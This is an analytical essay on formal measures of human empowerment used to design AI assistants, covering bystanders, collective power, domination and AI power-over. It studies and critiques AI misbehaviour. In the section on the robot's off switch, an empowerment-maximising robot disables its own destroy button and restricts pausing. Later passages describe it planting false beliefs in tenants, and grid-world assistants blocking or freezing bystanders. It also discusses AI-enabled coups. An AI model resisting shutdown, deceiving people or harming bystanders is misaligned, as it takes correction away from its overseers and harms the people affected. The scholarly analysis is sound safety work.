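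Neutrality is the most contestable axiom. It lets an assistant avoid judging anybody's goals, but it treats choosing a husband and choosing a paint colour alike. If the list of goals contains 16 shades of white and two possible husbands, a woman who can choose only the paint has 4 bits of power, and one who can choose only the husband has 1. Kabeer would have considered the second woman more empowered, and Lukes thought that nobody could compare people's overall power without judging which interests matter. Heitzig and Potham recognise that a list can divide some goals more finely than others, and suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal. This removes one way to rig the list, but somebody still has to decide how finely to describe the world. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot that maximises this kind of measure can also game the choice of goals.

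Counting goals instead of capacity can change how situations rank. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues scored 50,000 random situations in which every outcome was a possible goal, so no influence could be useless. Even then, the rankings by capacity and by individual power agreed only moderately, with an average rank correlation of 0.58, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

### Adding up people, times and risks

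An assistant that affects several people needs some way to weigh their powers. Heitzig and Potham combine them as

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum now runs over people and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the measure opposes inequality. They call one of the axioms behind this formula individualism, because it makes P depend only on the separate powers of individuals. Anonymity demands that it not matter who has which power. Inequality aversion demands that P rise when power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one, as long as this doesn't reverse their positions. Under another axiom, disempowerment focus, adding somebody with unlimited power leaves P unchanged.

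With two tenants and ξ = 1, P is 1 if each tenant has 2 bits, about 0.68 if one has 3 bits and the other has 1, and about −0.09 if one has 4 and the other has none.

Heitzig and Potham also wanted to protect a person's last choice between two options, which is worth 1 bit at any value of ζ. With ξ = 1, if two tenants have 1 bit each and one loses hers, no gain to the other can make up for it. But the protection depends on how many people gain. If three tenants have 1 bit each, P goes up when one loses her last choice and the other two both rise above 2 bits. To protect one tenant against any gains by 19 neighbours who start with 1 bit each, ξ would have to be at least log₂ 20, or about 4.3. Protecting one resident of a large city would take a much higher value, so the protection is weaker than a right.

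The remaining steps combine P over time and then over possible futures:

T = −log₂ Σ γᵣᵘ 2^(−ηPᵤ)

L = −log₂ E[2^(−ρT)]

Here Pᵤ is the value of P after u time steps, γᵣ makes later times count for less, and E is the average over everything that might happen. Most of the axioms repeat the earlier ones, but the impatience axiom requires power now to count for more than the same power later. The two new parameters, η and ρ, make the robot prefer steady power to power that rises and falls, and certain power to a gamble. At ρ = 1, for example, an equal chance of T being 1 or 3 is worth about 1.68, less than a certain 2. The axioms would also have allowed a robot that was indifferent to such variation or even liked it. Heitzig and Potham chose to rule this out because they wanted a cautious robot, which is a reasonable preference.

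The robot is designed to pick actions at random, favoring those with higher scores, rather than always taking the highest-scoring one. The formulas will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and a robot that pushed the formulas to the limit might damage those aspects.

### Shorter menus and second questions

The formulas lead to predictions about how such a robot would behave. One is that it would limit the number of options it offers. Heitzig and Potham assume that people sometimes choose the wrong item, and do so more often when the menu is longer. If the item a person wants is nine times as likely to catch her choice as any other single item, she gets it with probability 9/(k + 8) from a menu of k items. At ζ = 2 her power is then:

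| Items on the menu | Chance of getting the one she wants | Individual power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 90% | 0.70 bits |
| 4 | 75% | 1.17 bits |
| 8 | 56% | 1.34 bits |
| 16 | 38% | 1.17 bits |
| 32 | 23% | 0.70 bits |

The robot would tend to offer eight. A robot that maximised channel capacity would offer as many as it could, because capacity doesn't take her mistakes into account.

A menu of eight items is better than one of 32, but it is hard to call it considerate when she gets the wrong item 44 per cent of the time. At ζ = 2, the best menu always leaves the person with a success rate only a little above one half, because the formula makes the menu longer for people who choose more carefully. A success rate of about 90 per cent would require a ζ of about 10. Heitzig and Potham are right that their robot would stop adding options at some point, but with their preferred setting it would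 stop rather late.

Their other prediction, that a robot would ask people to confirm their instructions, is more attractive. Suppose a person wants a robot to do either A or B, and each time she speaks there is a 10 per cent chance that she says the wrong thing. If the robot obeys at once, she gets what she wants 90 per cent of the time. Now suppose it asks her to confirm, and starts again whenever her two answers disagree. In each round, both answers are right with probability 0.9² = 0.81 and both are wrong with probability 0.1² = 0.01. So she eventually gets what she wants with probability 0.81/0.82, or nearly 99 per cent.

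A second confirmation would raise this to almost 99.9 per cent but take longer. With γ = 0.99, her capability for each goal is 0.891 if the robot doesn't ask, 0.964 if it asks once and 0.958 if it asks twice, so it asks once. (The 2025 paper reported that it asks twice with the same settings.) The robot obeys in the end, since otherwise she couldn't attain either goal.

The calculation assumes that her mistakes are independent. Someone who clicks "yes" on every confirmation box without reading it will also confirm her mistakes, so asking her only adds delay. The robot would need to distinguish her from someone who reads the question.

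Heitzig and Potham also expect the robot to make binding commitments, because people can plan better when they know how it will react. They also work out when it would let people pause or destroy it. They deduced all of these results from small models. The 2026 paper announces a companion paper with experiments, which does not seem to have appeared yet.

The 2025 paper included one experiment, on a small grid where a locked door stood between a person and the square she wanted to reach. The robot didn't know which square that was and treated every open one as a possible goal. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way. It wasn't rewarded for any of these steps, so the experiment shows that a robot can discover useful help from this objective alone. But the experiment can't show that counting goals is better than maximising channel capacity,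 because a robot that did the latter would probably have opened the door too, since that lets the person reach more squares.

### Which power is this?

All these measures formalise an individual's power-to, meaning what one person could bring about whether or not she tries. Heitzig and Potham's version is close to what Morriss called ableness, because a locked door reduces it even if the person's skills stay the same. It also fits Pansardi's point that what someone can do depends on other people, since C takes others' likely behaviour into account, though it still attributes power to one person at a time.

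The formulas include power-over only as a kind of power-to, much as Allen and the later Lukes thought it should be treated. A landlord's ability to evict his tenant adds to his measured power, I, and evicting her would lower hers, but the formulas don't record that he is the one who can do this to her.

The measures also differ from the power that Held described. A mothering person wants the child to manage without her, but C counts whatever a person can do with the robot's help, so someone who can do nothing without the robot may score very highly. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot plan as if it might break down at any time. It would then have a reason to teach people to do things for themselves, though only in proportion to how likely it thought a breakdown was.

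The measure's origins help explain this difference. Heitzig and Potham drew on the economist Amartya Sen, whose capability approach judges how well off people are by what they can do and be. They cite Lukes for the idea that power involves attaining goals. They took many of their axioms from welfare economics, where theorists had long used similar ones to combine the interests of separate individuals. They did not draw on Follett, Arendt or the feminist theorists of power.

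## What measures of individual power miss about bystanders and groups

Du, Myers and their colleagues trained assistants in settings where the only person was the one being helped, but homes and hospitals are more crowded. A robot that works for a nurse also moves among patients and other staff, and a robot that clears a tenant's hallway by stacking her boxes on the stairs makes life harder for her neighbour. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how often assistants take power away from a bystander, meaning a person they affect but aren't there to help.

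### Helping one person at another's expense

The experiments take place on small grids with walls and movable boxes. Two simulated people each take the shortest route to a goal, and either can succeed without the other failing. The assistant works for one of them, the user, and the other is the bystander.

To score a person's power at a given moment, Yang and colleagues use an approximation of channel-capacity empowerment. For each first move she could make, a program simulates many futures in which everybody then moves at random. It calculates how many bits her first move reveals about where she will be after three steps. Someone hemmed into a single square scores zero, because she will still be there whatever she tries. Adding up the bystander's scores over time, with later steps counting for less, and averaging over starting positions gives a total, J. The amount of disempowerment is then

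D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

and the trained assistant disempowers the bystander if D is above zero. The reference assistant acts at random.

The first version of the paper showed the effect in four example grids. In one, the user and the bystander could stand on the same goal square, but the assistant still blocked the bystander's hallway with a box. It did so under all four objectives the researchers tried, including the one from Du and colleagues. The revised version, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tests 400 generated layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. It also compares an assistant that maximises the user's empowerment with one that acts on the user's goal. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost power, with standard errors.

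| What the assistant can do | Maximising empowerment | Goal inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push boxes next to it | 43% ± 5.0 | 49% ± 5.0 |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% ± 5.0 | 61% ± 4.9 |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% ± 4.6 | 58% ± 4.9 |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% ± 4.4 | 96% ± 2.0 |

Across the 400 layouts, the bystander lost power in 39 per cent of cases under the empowerment objective and 66 per cent under goal inference. The program that generated the layouts put boxes around the user so that she would need help, and the definition counts any loss of power, however small, so these figures don't estimate how often a robot would harm people in real buildings. The comparison between the two objectives is more informative, because both were tested on the same layouts. The difference was not statistically significant for the two weaker assistants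 (p = 0.39 and p = 0.47) but was for the two stronger ones (p < 0.01).

When the assistant was most capable, knowing what the user wanted made things worse for the bystander. Wrong guesses about the user's goal probably don't explain this, since an appendix indicates that an assistant pursuing that goal could observe it. That assistant had no incentive to consider anything else, including the effects on the bystander.

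### Blocking, omission and freezing

Some of the worst layouts show how the bystanders lost power. An assistant that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run while the bystander kept trying to reach it. This happened only under the empowerment objective. An assistant that could also pull boxes sometimes built a narrow gap out of them and stood in it until the user came that way, though it didn't do so in every training run.

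In another layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner. The assistant could move any box on the grid but left her there, because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. Yang and colleagues call this disempowerment by omission. It counts as a loss only because they compare the assistant with one that moves boxes at random, which would sometimes free her by accident. Compared with having no assistant at all, she lost nothing. Whether failing to help someone takes away her power is an old question in ethics, and Yang and colleagues answer it through their definition without much argument. But their answer seems reasonable for a robot that could free her with almost no effort.

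Freezing was the most direct method, and some assistants froze the bystander whenever she tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inference assistant treated her movements as noise that interfered with the user's progress. The empowerment assistant had less reason to freeze her, because its calculations already assumed that she would move at random. That may well be right, but the random assistant used as the reference could also have played a part. If it can freeze people, it will sometimes do so, which lowers the standard the trained assistant has to meet. In any case, the fall from 31 to 27 per cent is well within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that being able to freeze people makes an assistant safer.

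The paper also proves a theorem about when disempowerment occurs, though the theorem mostly tallies gains and losses. If an assistant chooses actions that help the user at the bystander's expense more often than the reference does, and nothing else it does makes up for the loss, the bystander ends up worse off. The theorem is useful because it emphasizes what the assistant chooses. For example, a corridor that a box could block is harmless as long as the assistant leaves it open.

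Assistants that never move anything can also leave bystanders worse off. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on chatbots and similar assistants, describes what happens when several people share an account. Members of a household used the visible histories to check whether others were keeping the rules. Some users responded by deleting their histories or leaving out sensitive details, and private questions about a quarrel were later used as ammunition in it. Parents who could see their children's prompts inspected them or required permission. A grid experiment would not detect these losses, because they change what people know about one another, and so who can hold whom to account, without restricting where anyone can move.

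### Adding the bystander to the objective

To protect the bystander, Yang and colleagues tried a joint objective that adds the bystander's empowerment to the user's, with equal weights. They tested it on 110 further layouts in which each person had to pick up a key before her goal would count. The ordinary empowerment assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest.

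Across the 106 layouts, the bystander reached her goal more often but the user reached hers less often, and both changes were statistically significant (p < 0.001). In the one layout that the paper illustrates, both people were still better off than with a random assistant. Yang and colleagues remark that an assistant that helps its user less in order to preserve someone else's agency may be better aligned with the values of society at large. A customer who had paid for the robot might disagree, though she would probably want other people's robots to work that way.

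However, equal weights can still favour taking power from the bystander. Suppose an assistant could raise the user's power from 2 bits to 4 by taking away the bystander's last choice, which is worth 1 bit. The sum would rise from 3 bits to 4, so the joint objective would favour doing it. Heitzig and Potham's inequality-averse total would instead fall from about 0.42 to −0.09 (with ξ = 1), and their robot would tend to leave the bystander alone. Both approaches require the robot to have a good idea of what each bystander can do, and Yang and colleagues doubt that an assistant would know this about every passer-by.

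### Two people and a gate

All these totals start from a separate score for each person, as Heitzig and Potham's individualism axiom requires. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) also scores each agent separately, treating its own actions as the signal and everyone else's as noise. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues model only one robot and one person. Treating other people as noise is a sensible way to work out what somebody can do in a crowd of strangers, but it misses what tenants at a meeting can do together.

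An invented example shows what gets lost. It uses Heitzig and Potham's formula for individual power with ζ = 2, and ignores delay.

- **World A:** Two people share one heavy gate, which opens only if both push it.
- **World B:** Each person has a light gate of her own with a faulty latch, and it opens half the time when she pushes.

Each person gets one chance to push. She is equally likely to want her gate open or shut this evening, and she pushes only if she wants it open. In world A, each can therefore expect a 50% chance that the other will push.

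| | World A | World B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of getting the gate open if she wants to | ½ | ½ |
| Chance of keeping it shut if she wants to | 1 | 1 |
| Each person's power | log₂(1 + ¼) ≈ 0.32 bits | log₂(1 + ¼) ≈ 0.32 bits |
| Total for both, with ξ = 1 | −0.68 bits | −0.68 bits |
| What the pair could attain on a joint plan | 1 bit | 0.64 bits |

The two worlds are equally good by the individual scores. But in world A the two people can agree to push together, which is certain to open the gate, or agree to leave it shut. As a pair they can choose freely between two outcomes, so their collective power is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. In world B, agreeing on a plan does not fix the faulty latches. The pair can aim for four outcomes, with chances of 1, ½, ½ and ¼, so its collective power is log₂(1 + ¼ + ¼ + 1/16), or about 0.64 bits, which is the sum of the two people's individual power.

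The individual scores in world A don't go up once the two have talked. Suppose they agree that both will push whenever either of them wants the gate open. Each person is now certain to get it open but has only an even chance of keeping it shut, because the other may want it open. Each person's score is again log₂(1 + ¼), and no other rule for settling their disagreements would raise both scores. This is because another of Heitzig and Potham's axioms has the robot average other people's behaviour over everything they might want. The calculation therefore leaves out the case where two people have settled on the same end, which is how Allen defined power-with.

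This could affect what a robot does. If the latches in world B improved slightly, so that the gates opened 51 times in 100, each person there would score about 0.33 bits. A robot choosing between the worlds would then favour B and replace a gate that two neighbours could open every time with two gates that fail almost half the time. That might suit neighbours who dislike each other, but the robot would make the same choice for neighbours who get on well.

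### Measuring what a group can do

To help AI agents work in teams, van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020) used a measure that does distinguish the two worlds. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, they calculated a single channel capacity from all the agents' actions together to the resulting state, which they describe as the group's empowerment "if seen as a single organism". This capacity is 1 bit in world A and 0.64 bits in world B. Yang and colleagues credit their joint objective to this work, but theirs is a sum of separate scores and would give 0.64 bits in both worlds.

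Treating a group as a single organism hides who within it holds power. If 20 tenants can each switch their own boiler on or off, their joint capacity is 20 bits. If the landlord takes over all 20 switches, the capacity of the whole building, landlord included, is still 20 bits.

Van der Heiden and colleagues also define transfer empowerment, how much one agent's action could affect what another agent does next. This comes closer than anything else in this work to Follett's circular response, in which people keep reacting to one another. But a sergeant whose soldiers obey every order also has high transfer empowerment. The researchers acknowledge that the measure does not capture whether a reaction is good, which mattered less in their case because they combined it with a reward for doing the team's task.

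Heitzig and Potham sketch a more promising alternative in a footnote. A robot could work out how well each group could attain collective goals, then base the total on the power of all groups instead of individuals alone. Individual scores would still count, since a group can have one member. The landlord with 20 switches would no longer score as well as 20 tenants with one each, because any group without him would have no power over the heating.

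The two-line footnote leaves the hard parts unresolved. Twenty tenants can form 1,048,575 different groups, so a robot would need a way to decide which of them matter and a realistic model of how each group behaves. The 1 bit in world A assumes that the two people can make an agreement and keep it. If each of them turns up to push only nine times in ten, the gate opens with probability 0.81 and their collective power falls to about 0.73 bits. If they have never met, it may be no higher than before. This dependence on agreement is a point in favour of the idea, because it would give a robot a reason to introduce neighbours to each other and help them keep their promises. Arendt thought that promises were what allowed a group's power to last, and here the robot could calculate how much collective power is lost when a promise is broken.

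### False beliefs about the neighbours

Heitzig and Potham warn that their robot might deliberately give people false beliefs about one another. They expect this where people who predict each other correctly would settle on something bad for everyone and would do better if they were mistaken. They are not sure this would be wrong, since the robot would do it only when it increased human power as they measure it.

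The rent strike that needs 15 of the 20 tenants is an example. Suppose each tenant would join if she thought enough of the others would, but each correctly believes that hardly anyone will. A robot then tells every tenant that the other 19 have already promised to strike. All 20 withhold their rent, and the landlord mends the roof. Each tenant can now get something she couldn't get the day before, so she has more power according to the formula.

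Follett would have denied that the tenants have gained any power-with. She thought people develop it by responding to what the others actually want and do, and these tenants have responded only to a message. They have learned nothing about each other, and they would need another message to strike again. The robot could also end the strike with a message. The tenants can't bargain with the landlord because nobody has discussed what to ask for.

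Arendt's view is harder to work out. On Presbey's reading, deceived people can still generate power, as long as they cooperate willingly. But in the usual cases, a leader lies to his followers about the world or an enemy, and they really have joined together behind him. These tenants are relying on promises that nobody made. The first one who thanks a neighbour for her promise will discover this, and the tenants may then be slower to believe a promise that somebody does make. If so, the lie has reduced their ability to act in concert, which is what Arendt meant by power.

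The robot could have got the same result honestly, by telling the tenants that most of them would strike if the others did. A far-sighted robot would have some reason to prefer honesty, since people who catch it lying will be harder to help later. But under Heitzig and Potham's formula that reason is only practical, and a lie that nobody ever discovered would count as pure gain.

They propose a penalty for misleading people. In the 2025 version of their work, the robot models what each person believes about the others separately from its own predictions of what the others will do, and the penalty would grow with the gap between the two. It would discourage a robot from telling one tenant that her neighbours were on strike when they weren't, so that she struck alone. But the 20 messages would create no gap to penalise, because each tenant believes that the others will strike, and that belief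 leads them all to strike. The opposite lie would also go unpenalised. If a robot that wanted to spare the landlord told every tenant that the rest meant to pay, they would all pay, and their beliefs about each other would again be accurate. The penalty applies only to false predictions, and the only false part of either lie is the claim about what people had promised or intended before the robot stepped in.

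### What else a collective measure would count

A measure of collective power would rate the shared gate correctly, but it would also reward some abilities that nobody should want a robot to increase. Suppose the gate is the only way out of a yard where a third person is standing. The pair's power over the gate is still 1 bit, whether they mean to let her out or keep her in. If Heitzig and Potham's neutrality between goals extended to groups, the Memphis lynch mob's ability to take three men from a jail would count like any other, and so would the lysine firms' ability to raise the world price. None of the five firms could have raised the price alone, so a robot trying to increase collective power might help them by arranging a meeting.

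The victims' losses would count against this, but the formula's protection for a person's last choice weakens as more others gain, and counting groups adds many more who can gain. Suppose the robot combined the powers of groups as it does those of individuals, and 20 neighbours turned on one outsider. Over a million groups that exclude her might gain. If each started with 1 bit, protecting her against all of them would take a ξ of 20, compared with about 4.4 for the 20 individuals alone. Counting groups as well as people would therefore make it easier for a well-organised majority to outweigh the person it harms, unless the robot gave groups much less weight than individuals.

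The tenants' association and the lysine cartel can have the same collective power but differ in what they can do to people outside the group, and in what those people could already do to them. Heitzig and Potham write that they did not investigate how far people can affect one another's power, and leave that question to later research.

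## Whether AI that empowers people also needs limits on domination

A robot that tried to increase everyone's power might not need a separate account of who can do what to whom. If domination always reduces what its victims can do, the robot would work against it to increase their power, just as it would unlock a door for them.

### Why empowerment might be enough

The argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who dominates another person reduces what that person can do.
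2. The robot's objective counts everyone whom its actions affect.
3. The objective gives most weight to the people with least power.
4. So the robot will avoid helping anyone to dominate others, and will tend to undo domination where it finds it.

Heitzig and Potham designed formulas that support this argument. They expect their robot to be cautious about giving someone the means to harm himself, and more cautious about giving him the means to harm others, because the formulas penalise inequality. The robot would usually split a sum of money equally between two people. Its designers also wouldn't need to define domination, which Allen, Wartenberg and Pettit each defined differently.

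Step 2 describes these formulas but not the assistants researchers have built, which often take power from bystanders. A company also has an obvious reason to build robots that favour its customers.

Step 3 is weaker than it looks, because an objective that favours the weakest can still concentrate power. Suppose a robot has a grant to give to two tenants who have nothing. Half the grant would add only half a bit to a tenant's power, but the whole grant would pay the deposit on a house and add 4 bits. With ξ = 1, an equal split gives a total of −0.5 and giving everything to one tenant gives about −0.09, so the robot would give everything to one tenant. Heitzig and Potham recognise that this can happen when large sums buy disproportionately more power than small ones. The tenant who gets nothing is no worse off than before, but if she then rents a room in the other's house, the robot's choice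 will have made the other tenant her landlord.

### The landlord who would never evict anyone

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit raises a deeper problem for step 1. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that one party dominates a person if it has the capacity to interfere in her choices at will and nothing makes it consider her interests, even if it never interferes. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes all his life, but he is still dominated because his master could stop him at any time.

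The formulas count interference only to the extent that the robot's model predicts it. Suppose a tenant might want to stay in her flat or to leave it, and p is the chance that the landlord evicts her if she wants to stay. Ignoring delay, and with ζ = 2, her power is log₂(1 + (1 − p)²), which is 0.32 bits if p is ½ and 0.86 bits if p is 0.1. If p is zero, she has 1 bit, the same as she would have with a lease that forbade him to evict her, so the formulas would give the robot no reason to get her the lease.

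The measure does capture some of what worried Pettit. It depends on what would happen if she pursued each possible goal, including complaining about the damp and keeping her flat. If the landlord would evict anyone who complained, her score is low even if no tenant has ever dared to. The robot also averages the landlord's behaviour over all his possible goals, rather than relying on his seeming kind. If a quarter of those goals require an empty flat, and he would evict her only for those, she has 0.64 bits and the lease adds another 0.36.

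But the robot's model can include people's habits as well as their goals, and a landlord who would never think of evicting anyone, whatever he wanted, again counts as no loss to the tenant. Heitzig and Potham also suggest a version in which the robot gradually learns what people actually want. As it learned that the landlord was kind, it would place less and less value on the lease.

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have argued against Pettit that the probability of interference is what matters. On their view, the formula is right because a landlord who certainly won't evict his tenant takes nothing from her. Pettit can reply that she still needs the landlord's permission to stay. Whoever is right, a lease would protect her if the landlord died and left the building to his nephew, or if the robot had misjudged him. A robot designed to allow for errors in its model should therefore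 favor giving her one.

### Power over a great many people

In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) gives a different reason for putting power-over first when thinking about AI. He agrees that AI increases people's power-to, and does so unevenly. But he thinks theories of distributive justice can deal with that, because more power to do harmless things is good and the main question is how to share it. Power-over raises questions that fair distribution doesn't settle. Even if everybody had an equally good assistant, one company might still decide what all the assistants would refuse to do.

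This is a good argument for treating power-over separately, though Lazar makes power-to sound too much like something a government could hand out. Tenants who can organise a strike had to create that ability among themselves.

Lazar judges power-over by how strongly it affects people, how much of their lives it covers and how many people are subject to it. Someone may have very little power over each member of a large population but a great deal over the population as a whole. Suppose ten million voters are evenly split between two parties, and an assistant persuades one in 500 of the first party's supporters to switch. The second party wins by 20,000 votes, and whoever controls the assistant has chosen the government while influencing hardly anyone very much.

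The formulas would also count domination as a gain in an election. One vote will almost certainly make no difference, so whichever party a voter favours has an even chance of winning. If her only two possible goals are a win for one party and a win for the other, her power is log₂(¼ + ¼) = −1 bit. If a company then fixes the result, one party is certain to win and the other to lose, and her power rises to log₂(1 + 0) = 0 bits. The same is true of every other voter. This follows from the reliability axiom, so any permitted value of ζ would give some gain. The robot would also consider what the winners might do in office, which could well reverse its judgment. But it would still treat the loss of a genuine election as an improvement in itself, because its formulas treat the other voters as a source of chance rather than as people she is making a decision with.

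### What happens in conversations

Lazar thinks that AI systems can hold power themselves, as well as being tools that others use to exercise it. On his account, A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and is not under anyone else's effective control. He calls chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear cases. They are less clear on the last condition than he suggests, because companies train these systems and can withdraw them. When a chatbot refuses a request, the company, rather than the chatbot, may be what has power over the user.

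In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for signs that chatbots disempower their users. The two lead researchers were then working at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team used language models to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They count a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgments aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Transcripts seldom show a person's values, so the team mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

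| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
| --- | --- |
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against her own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3% |

These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of the first kind. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software. Some users sent family members or romantic interests messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

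The figures are rough. The model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale had only four levels. The researchers think they missed many cases of actual harm, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never mention it to the chatbot. They also found that the potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but only among conversations users chose to rate, so a change in which users gave ratings could explain the rise.

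Their most worrying result is that users approved of these conversations more often than average. A company that trained its chatbot to win approval could therefore unintentionally make the problem worse. Users' freedom to leave is also a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the people most affected may be the least inclined to go. Sharma and colleagues allow that some people may simply want to defer to someone, and don't regard this as harmful in itself.

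The study can't show whether Claude or Anthropic dominates anyone in Pettit's sense, because its definition of empowerment covers how people fare within their circumstances. Even a prisoner counts as empowered if he understands his position and acts on his values, and so could the slave with the kind master.

### The robot and its off switch

An empowering robot could avoid distorting anyone's beliefs and still be hard to stop. Heitzig and Potham worked out what their robot would do if it could enable or disable its own pause and destroy buttons. In their model, one person can do more with the robot's help than without it. She loses that help temporarily if she pauses the robot and permanently if she destroys it. But a working button gives her an extra choice, which counts as power. They conclude that the robot will usually leave the pause button working and disable the destroy button.

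How much pausing it tolerates depends on how useful it is. In their example the person has 100 bits of power with the robot and 90 without it, and the robot leaves the pause button on if the chance that she pauses it at each step is below about one in 11. That is too generous, because their proof raises the number of bits to a power, whereas their formula for long-term power raises 2 to a power that depends on the number of bits. If the formula is applied as they define it, with ξ = η = 1, the condition is

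γᵣp < 1 / (2ᵈ − 1)

where p is the chance that she pauses the robot and d is the number of bits that its help is worth. A robot whose help is worth 1 bit always allows pausing. At 3 bits p has to be below about one in 7, and at 10 bits below about one in 1,000.

The more people depend on the robot, the less it will let them stop it. There is a decent reason for this, since a patient who relies on it for care could suffer badly if somebody paused it. But she can pause it only as long as it chooses to leave the button connected. By Pettit's definition the robot dominates her, however well it treats her, and by Lazar's test it has power over her once nobody else can control it.

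Heitzig and Potham also expect that the robot might gain more power than it gives people. For example, if it does scientific research and explains its findings, people may be unable to understand some of them. The robot's objective counts only human power, so it doesn't penalize the robot's own gains. They think it debatable whether this is a problem if people are also becoming more powerful. It seems to be a problem if the robot's lead makes it harder for people to correct its mistakes.

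Their most useful remedy is to make the robot plan as though it might one day become corrupted and try to reduce human power. It would then have a reason to keep the destroy button working, so that people could stop its corrupted successor. They don't calculate how likely the corruption would have to be for this to work. But the designers would have to choose that probability, and if they chose it to keep the button working, they would be imposing a limit from outside.

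### Mothers instead of assistants

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, doubts that people can keep control of AI systems much smarter than themselves. In August 2025 he proposed giving such systems "maternal instincts". In *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*, Egan reports Hinton saying that the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. Fox Business reports that he prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because people can dismiss an assistant but not their own mother.

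Hinton is therefore deliberately proposing unchecked power and relying on the AI's motives to make it safe. His model also exaggerates how much control a baby has. A baby can get its mother out of bed at night, but it has no say in where the family lives.

Held would have recognised Hinton's appeal to mothering, but her mothering person helps a child to manage without her, while the people in Hinton's analogy remain babies. According to a slide from a talk he gave in Toronto, quoted in BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, AI mothers would want people "to realize their full but rather limited potential". Real children also have other adults to look out for them. Hinton thinks only caring AIs could protect people from rogue ones, so the only outsiders able to step in would be other AIs.

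Other AI researchers disagreed with Hinton for different reasons. Fei-Fei Li called his proposal the wrong way to frame the problem and asked for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, wanted collaborative relationships between people and AI, which sounds closest to Follett's power-with. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, treated the idea as a simplified version of his own. The Decoder reports that he would build in guardrails that include both empathy and subservience to humans, although Hinton thinks subservience will fail.

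In *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, Boran (2026) called the metaphor sexist because it assumes that care and self-sacrifice come naturally to women. Hinton could avoid this objection as Held did, by saying that a man can do the mothering. Boran's other objection is harder to answer. A few companies are building these systems, and a caring machine may still serve the people who paid for it. She wants rules that hold those companies accountable.

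One small attempt to build what Hinton described is Balogh's (2026) *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*. It used a simulated "mother" to train a "child" network to care for others, such as by bringing thirsty people water when its own task would bring it more reward. The protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. Balogh also proved that if care only scales down the value of a harmful action, a large enough reward can still lead the network to choose that action. A veto that removes harmful actions from the available choices prevents this.

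This supports limits, because an empowerment objective is also a set of weights that a large enough gain can sometimes outweigh. But Balogh's guarantee holds in a tiny world with 27 types of situation, and only if someone defines harm beforehand and protects the veto from later changes. Hinton expects that most caring AIs would not want to get rid of their care, but Balogh has no general result on whether the network would choose to keep it.

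### Robot soldiers

Arendt argued that rulers need willing helpers, and her one exception was an army of robot soldiers, which would let one man kill whomever he pleased by pushing a button. But rulers also need officials to collect taxes and workers to produce what is taxed, and AI could replace many of them too.

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a slow version of this danger that can arise without anyone planning it. They call it gradual disempowerment. As Sharma and colleagues summarise it, AI outcompetes people for one role after another in the economy and in culture. Institutions come to need people less, and people lose their ability to keep those institutions in line with human values.

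People could lose leverage even while everyone's power-to is rising. An assistant might help a tenant repair her flat, treat her illnesses and run a small business, so that she could do more every year. But if her employer no longer needed her labour, she and her colleagues would gain nothing by withholding it. They would lose the leverage that, as Zheng points out, workers have because others need their work. An objective that added up individual abilities might not reflect this loss until somebody took advantage of it.

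*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought, describes a faster version. Even dictators currently depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. The report warns that a head of state, a military official or the leader of an AI company could replace them with AI systems loyal to him, perhaps secretly, or keep the most capable systems for himself.

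Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, addresses the same danger. It says people who seized power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, and it asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands". Claude should refuse to help anyone seize power this way, even if Anthropic asks, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

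None of these arguments depends on Arendt, and she would have described the danger differently in one respect. In her sense of the word, a man who ruled through robots would have no power, only violence, because nobody would be acting in concert with him. She expected rule by violence to be unstable because the people who carry it out can change their minds, but this source of instability might be missing if robots carried it out.

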